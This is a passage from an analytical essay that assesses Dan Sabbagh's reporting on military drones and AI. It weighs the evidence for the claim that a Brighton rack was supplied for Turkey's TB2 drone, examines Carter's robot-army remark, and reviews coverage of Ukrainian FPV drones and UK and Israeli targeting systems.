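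Ceri Gibbons, a researcher with the campaign group Brighton Against the Arms Trade, had collected the patents and other material in a dossier, which the Guardian verified. The checking mattered because the group had a reason to look for evidence against a local factory. But confirming that the documents were genuine did not by itself show that a rack had gone from Brighton to Turkey. An export licence or a delivery record would have been more direct proof.

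The dates fit the Guardian's account, which put the supply of the Hornet at around 2015. Baykar first test-fired a rocket from a TB2 in December of that year, and the Jane's article appeared five months later.

Selçuk Bayraktar, Baykar's chief technology officer and a son-in-law of Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, replied on Twitter. The two Turkish outlets reported his reply differently. Daily Sabah, a pro-government newspaper, quoted him as saying "We never got it from you", which would rule out any supply. Duvar English reported him as saying that Baykar was not buying the racks and never had. That would not rule out a loan or a free sample, which manufacturers sometimes provide for trials, so he and Jane's could both have been right.

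Bayraktar added that the British rack was very expensive and didn't work in all conditions, and that Baykar had designed a better and cheaper one. He evidently knew something about the Hornet, perhaps from testing it, though he could have learned the price from a sales meeting and the faults from other engineers. The Guardian had also reported that Baykar had its own rack, so the disagreement was about what Baykar had used before that.

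The British company probably supplied the rack. A specialist publisher had reported it at the time, the dates are consistent, and the man who denied it had a strong interest in his company's reputation for independence. He did not say what the TB2 carried in its first firing test.

The claim that the drone "could not have been developed without" the Hornet, as Duvar English put it, is much harder to support. Daily Sabah gave a narrower version, that the TB2 could not have fired missiles during its tests without it. Even if that was true of the 2015 tests, Baykar could have bought a rack elsewhere or finished its own sooner, as it was capable of building one and later did. *Turkey's rise as a drone power*, a peer-reviewed article, describes the country's armed drones as largely home-built and the product of a concerted state effort. The government had wanted such a weapon for years and was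 unlikely to give up over one component. The Hornet more likely saved Baykar some time, perhaps a lot of it.

Daily Sabah's figure of 93% local content doesn't settle the matter either. It describes the finished drone rather than the one Baykar was testing in 2015, and a small foreign part can be essential. When Canada suspended exports of the TB2's camera system in 2020, Baykar turned to a Turkish replacement. This suggests that losing an important foreign part was a serious but solvable problem for the company.

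The investigation also reported that Turkey's security forces had 86 armed TB2s and that TB2s had killed 449 people in a single operation. These figures show why the subject was important, but they do not measure what the Brighton factory contributed. Baykar had developed its own racks by 2019, so many of the 86 drones may never have carried a Hornet. The death toll also calls for caution, because counts of this kind often originate with the armed forces that carried out the strikes, who have the video but also have reasons to describe the dead as fighters.

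Bayraktar did agree that Turkey was among the top three countries in armed drone technology. The Guardian had instead ranked countries by use, calling Turkey the world's second biggest user of armed drones.

### Robots in the British army

In November 2020 Sabbagh published an article headlined "Robot soldiers could make up quarter of British army by 2030s". It was based on remarks by Gen Sir Nick Carter, then chief of the defence staff, the professional head of the British armed forces. Carter imagined a future force of 120,000 and guessed that "30,000 might be robots, who knows?"

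The fraction in the headline is correct, since 30,000 is a quarter of 120,000, and "could" fairly reflects what Carter said. But a headline has no room for his "who knows?", and someone who saw only the headline might have mistaken a guess for a plan. Sabbagh included the qualification in the article itself, so its readers would have understood how tentative the idea was. *Robot soldiers could make up quarter of British army*, an extract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, an American non-profit, gives Carter's full sentence, followed immediately by a statement that he was not setting any particular target.

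Sabbagh also explained why Carter might be talking about robots that week. The armed forces wanted a multi-year funding settlement, and the chancellor, Rishi Sunak, had just postponed the spending review that was supposed to provide one. Sabbagh wrote that Carter was lobbying in public for a long-term deal. Talking about robots was therefore partly a way to promote what the money could buy. Later that month the government promised defence an extra £16.5bn over four years.

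Carter's army of 120,000, including 30,000 robots, would have had 90,000 people, but the army's target at the time was only about 82,000 regular soldiers. He may have been including reservists or using round numbers. Either way, the robots would have been added to roughly the existing number of soldiers, whereas the phrase "robot soldiers" makes it sound as if they would replace them.

Whether 30,000 is a large number also depends on what counts as a robot. One machine in the article, the i9, was a small rotorcraft armed with two shotguns and meant for attacking people inside buildings. A person would pilot it, according to Robitzki's *Terminator, Too*, an account of the story for the technology site Futurism. The figure of 30,000 was wildly ambitious if only machines that can do a soldier's job count, but it is small if every machine like the i9 does. Ukraine uses about 200,000 drones a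 month, according to *UK drone transformation to strengthen Armed Forces*, a UK Government press release of June 2026, so 30,000 would last it less than five days.

Robitzki connected the story to Carter's warning about "escalation" and "miscalculation", which he took to mean that automated warfare could start a war by accident. Carter doesn't mention robots in the words Robitzki quoted. Payne (2020), a defence scholar at King's College London, used the figure in an essay on military leadership, asking what would change with 30,000 robot systems in the army. He wrote that nobody knew for sure, but he expected combat to stay distinctively human for a long time because robots and computers weren't good enough.

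In June 2026 the British government promised more than £5bn for drones over four years, including new uncrewed ground vehicles for the army and up to 24 "autonomous armed drones" to fly alongside its Apache helicopters by 2030. The announcement included no figure for robots as a share of the army.

### FPV drones in Ukraine

Sabbagh's report on FPV drones in Ukraine, "It is impossible to outrun them", covers weapons that armies were already using in enormous numbers. Ukraine had ordered 12 TB2 drones from Baykar in 2019, and they became famous in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion. But they were large and fairly slow, and Russian air defences soon made them risky to fly near the front. FPV drones, by contrast, are cheap enough for an army to lose one on every attack, and a single soldier can carry several.

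The title is almost literally true. Many FPV drones can fly at more than 100km an hour, several times as fast as a person can run, even without body armour. A pilot kilometres away can follow one person around a corner or through a doorway. Troops near the front have to avoid moving in the open, which makes it harder to bring up supplies or fetch the wounded. Car journeys that would once have been fairly safe can be among the most dangerous parts of a soldier's day.

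Sabbagh drew on interviews for this report, whereas he and McKernan had relied mainly on documents for the TB2 investigation. A patent or a trade article can help to establish who supplied a part, but only people who have flown or hidden from these drones can describe how the drones affect daily life at the front. Interviews are weaker evidence for totals, such as the share of casualties that drones cause. A pilot sees only the hits on his own screen and often can't tell whether the person survived. Drone units that depend on donations also have a reason to emphasise their successes.

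Trench Art, a publication on military affairs, reports that AI guidance has spread widely among Ukraine's FPV drones since 2025 and reached larger fixed-wing drones in 2026.

### Military AI and Sabbagh's own views

Sabbagh has also covered government policy on military AI. *Starmer pledges to make Britain 'battle-ready' with drones and AI* (Sabbagh, Stacey and Walker, 2025) reported on a strategic defence review that promised an extra £2bn for drones and a new centre to share knowledge about them. The defence secretary, John Healey, told MPs that the army would become "ten times more lethal" by combining drones and AI with tanks and artillery. It is hard to see what anyone would count to check this claim, because enemy casualties depend on the enemy as well as on the army's equipment.

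The plans grew over the following year. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a summary by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, lists over £5bn for military AI in the government's 2026 plan, as well as the £5bn for drones. It also lists £1.8bn for a Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to pass information quickly from the sensors that find a target to the weapons that can hit it. Such software can affect who dies in a war, but it is not an autonomous weapon because people still order the strikes.

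A July 2026 article in the directory of Sabbagh's work covers Tzayad, a command system with a similar purpose from the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems. Elbit had reported that Tzayad detected 850,000 targets during the wars in Gaza and Lebanon between October 2023 and the end of 2025. That is more than 1,000 a day, or about one every minute and a half. Military and independent experts warned that nobody could properly vet so many. Elbit later said that the figure reflected data in the system rather than confirmed targets. The number of separate targets could be much lower, since a system might record the same vehicle each time a sensor picked it up. Sabbagh probably wrote the article, but its listing in the directory does not prove it.

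The warnings in it come from the experts, whoever wrote it. A reporter may quote people because they are well informed, are in charge or disagree with someone else in the story, so the quotes don't show what he thinks. Sabbagh doesn't seem to have published an opinion on whether armies should use autonomous weapons, or on how far they should let software choose targets.

He is more forthcoming about how wars are going. The directory lists several pieces from 2026 whose headlines suggest analysis rather than news, including one in July on Donald Trump's decision to pause the bombing of Iran. Its main argument was that air power alone could not reliably force a change of regime or stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, and that Washington did not seem ready for a ground invasion. If Sabbagh wrote it, as seems likely, he was making a judgement about strategy.

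Another page called *Dan Sabbagh*, on the news site Improve the News, gives a clearer example. In a quotation dated 9 September 2024, he discusses Ukraine's surprise invasion of the Russian region of Kursk the month before. He thought Ukraine still appeared to have the momentum, but that the situation was "inherently unstable". The second judgment held up better than the first, as Russia counterattacked within days and had retaken most of the ground by the following spring.
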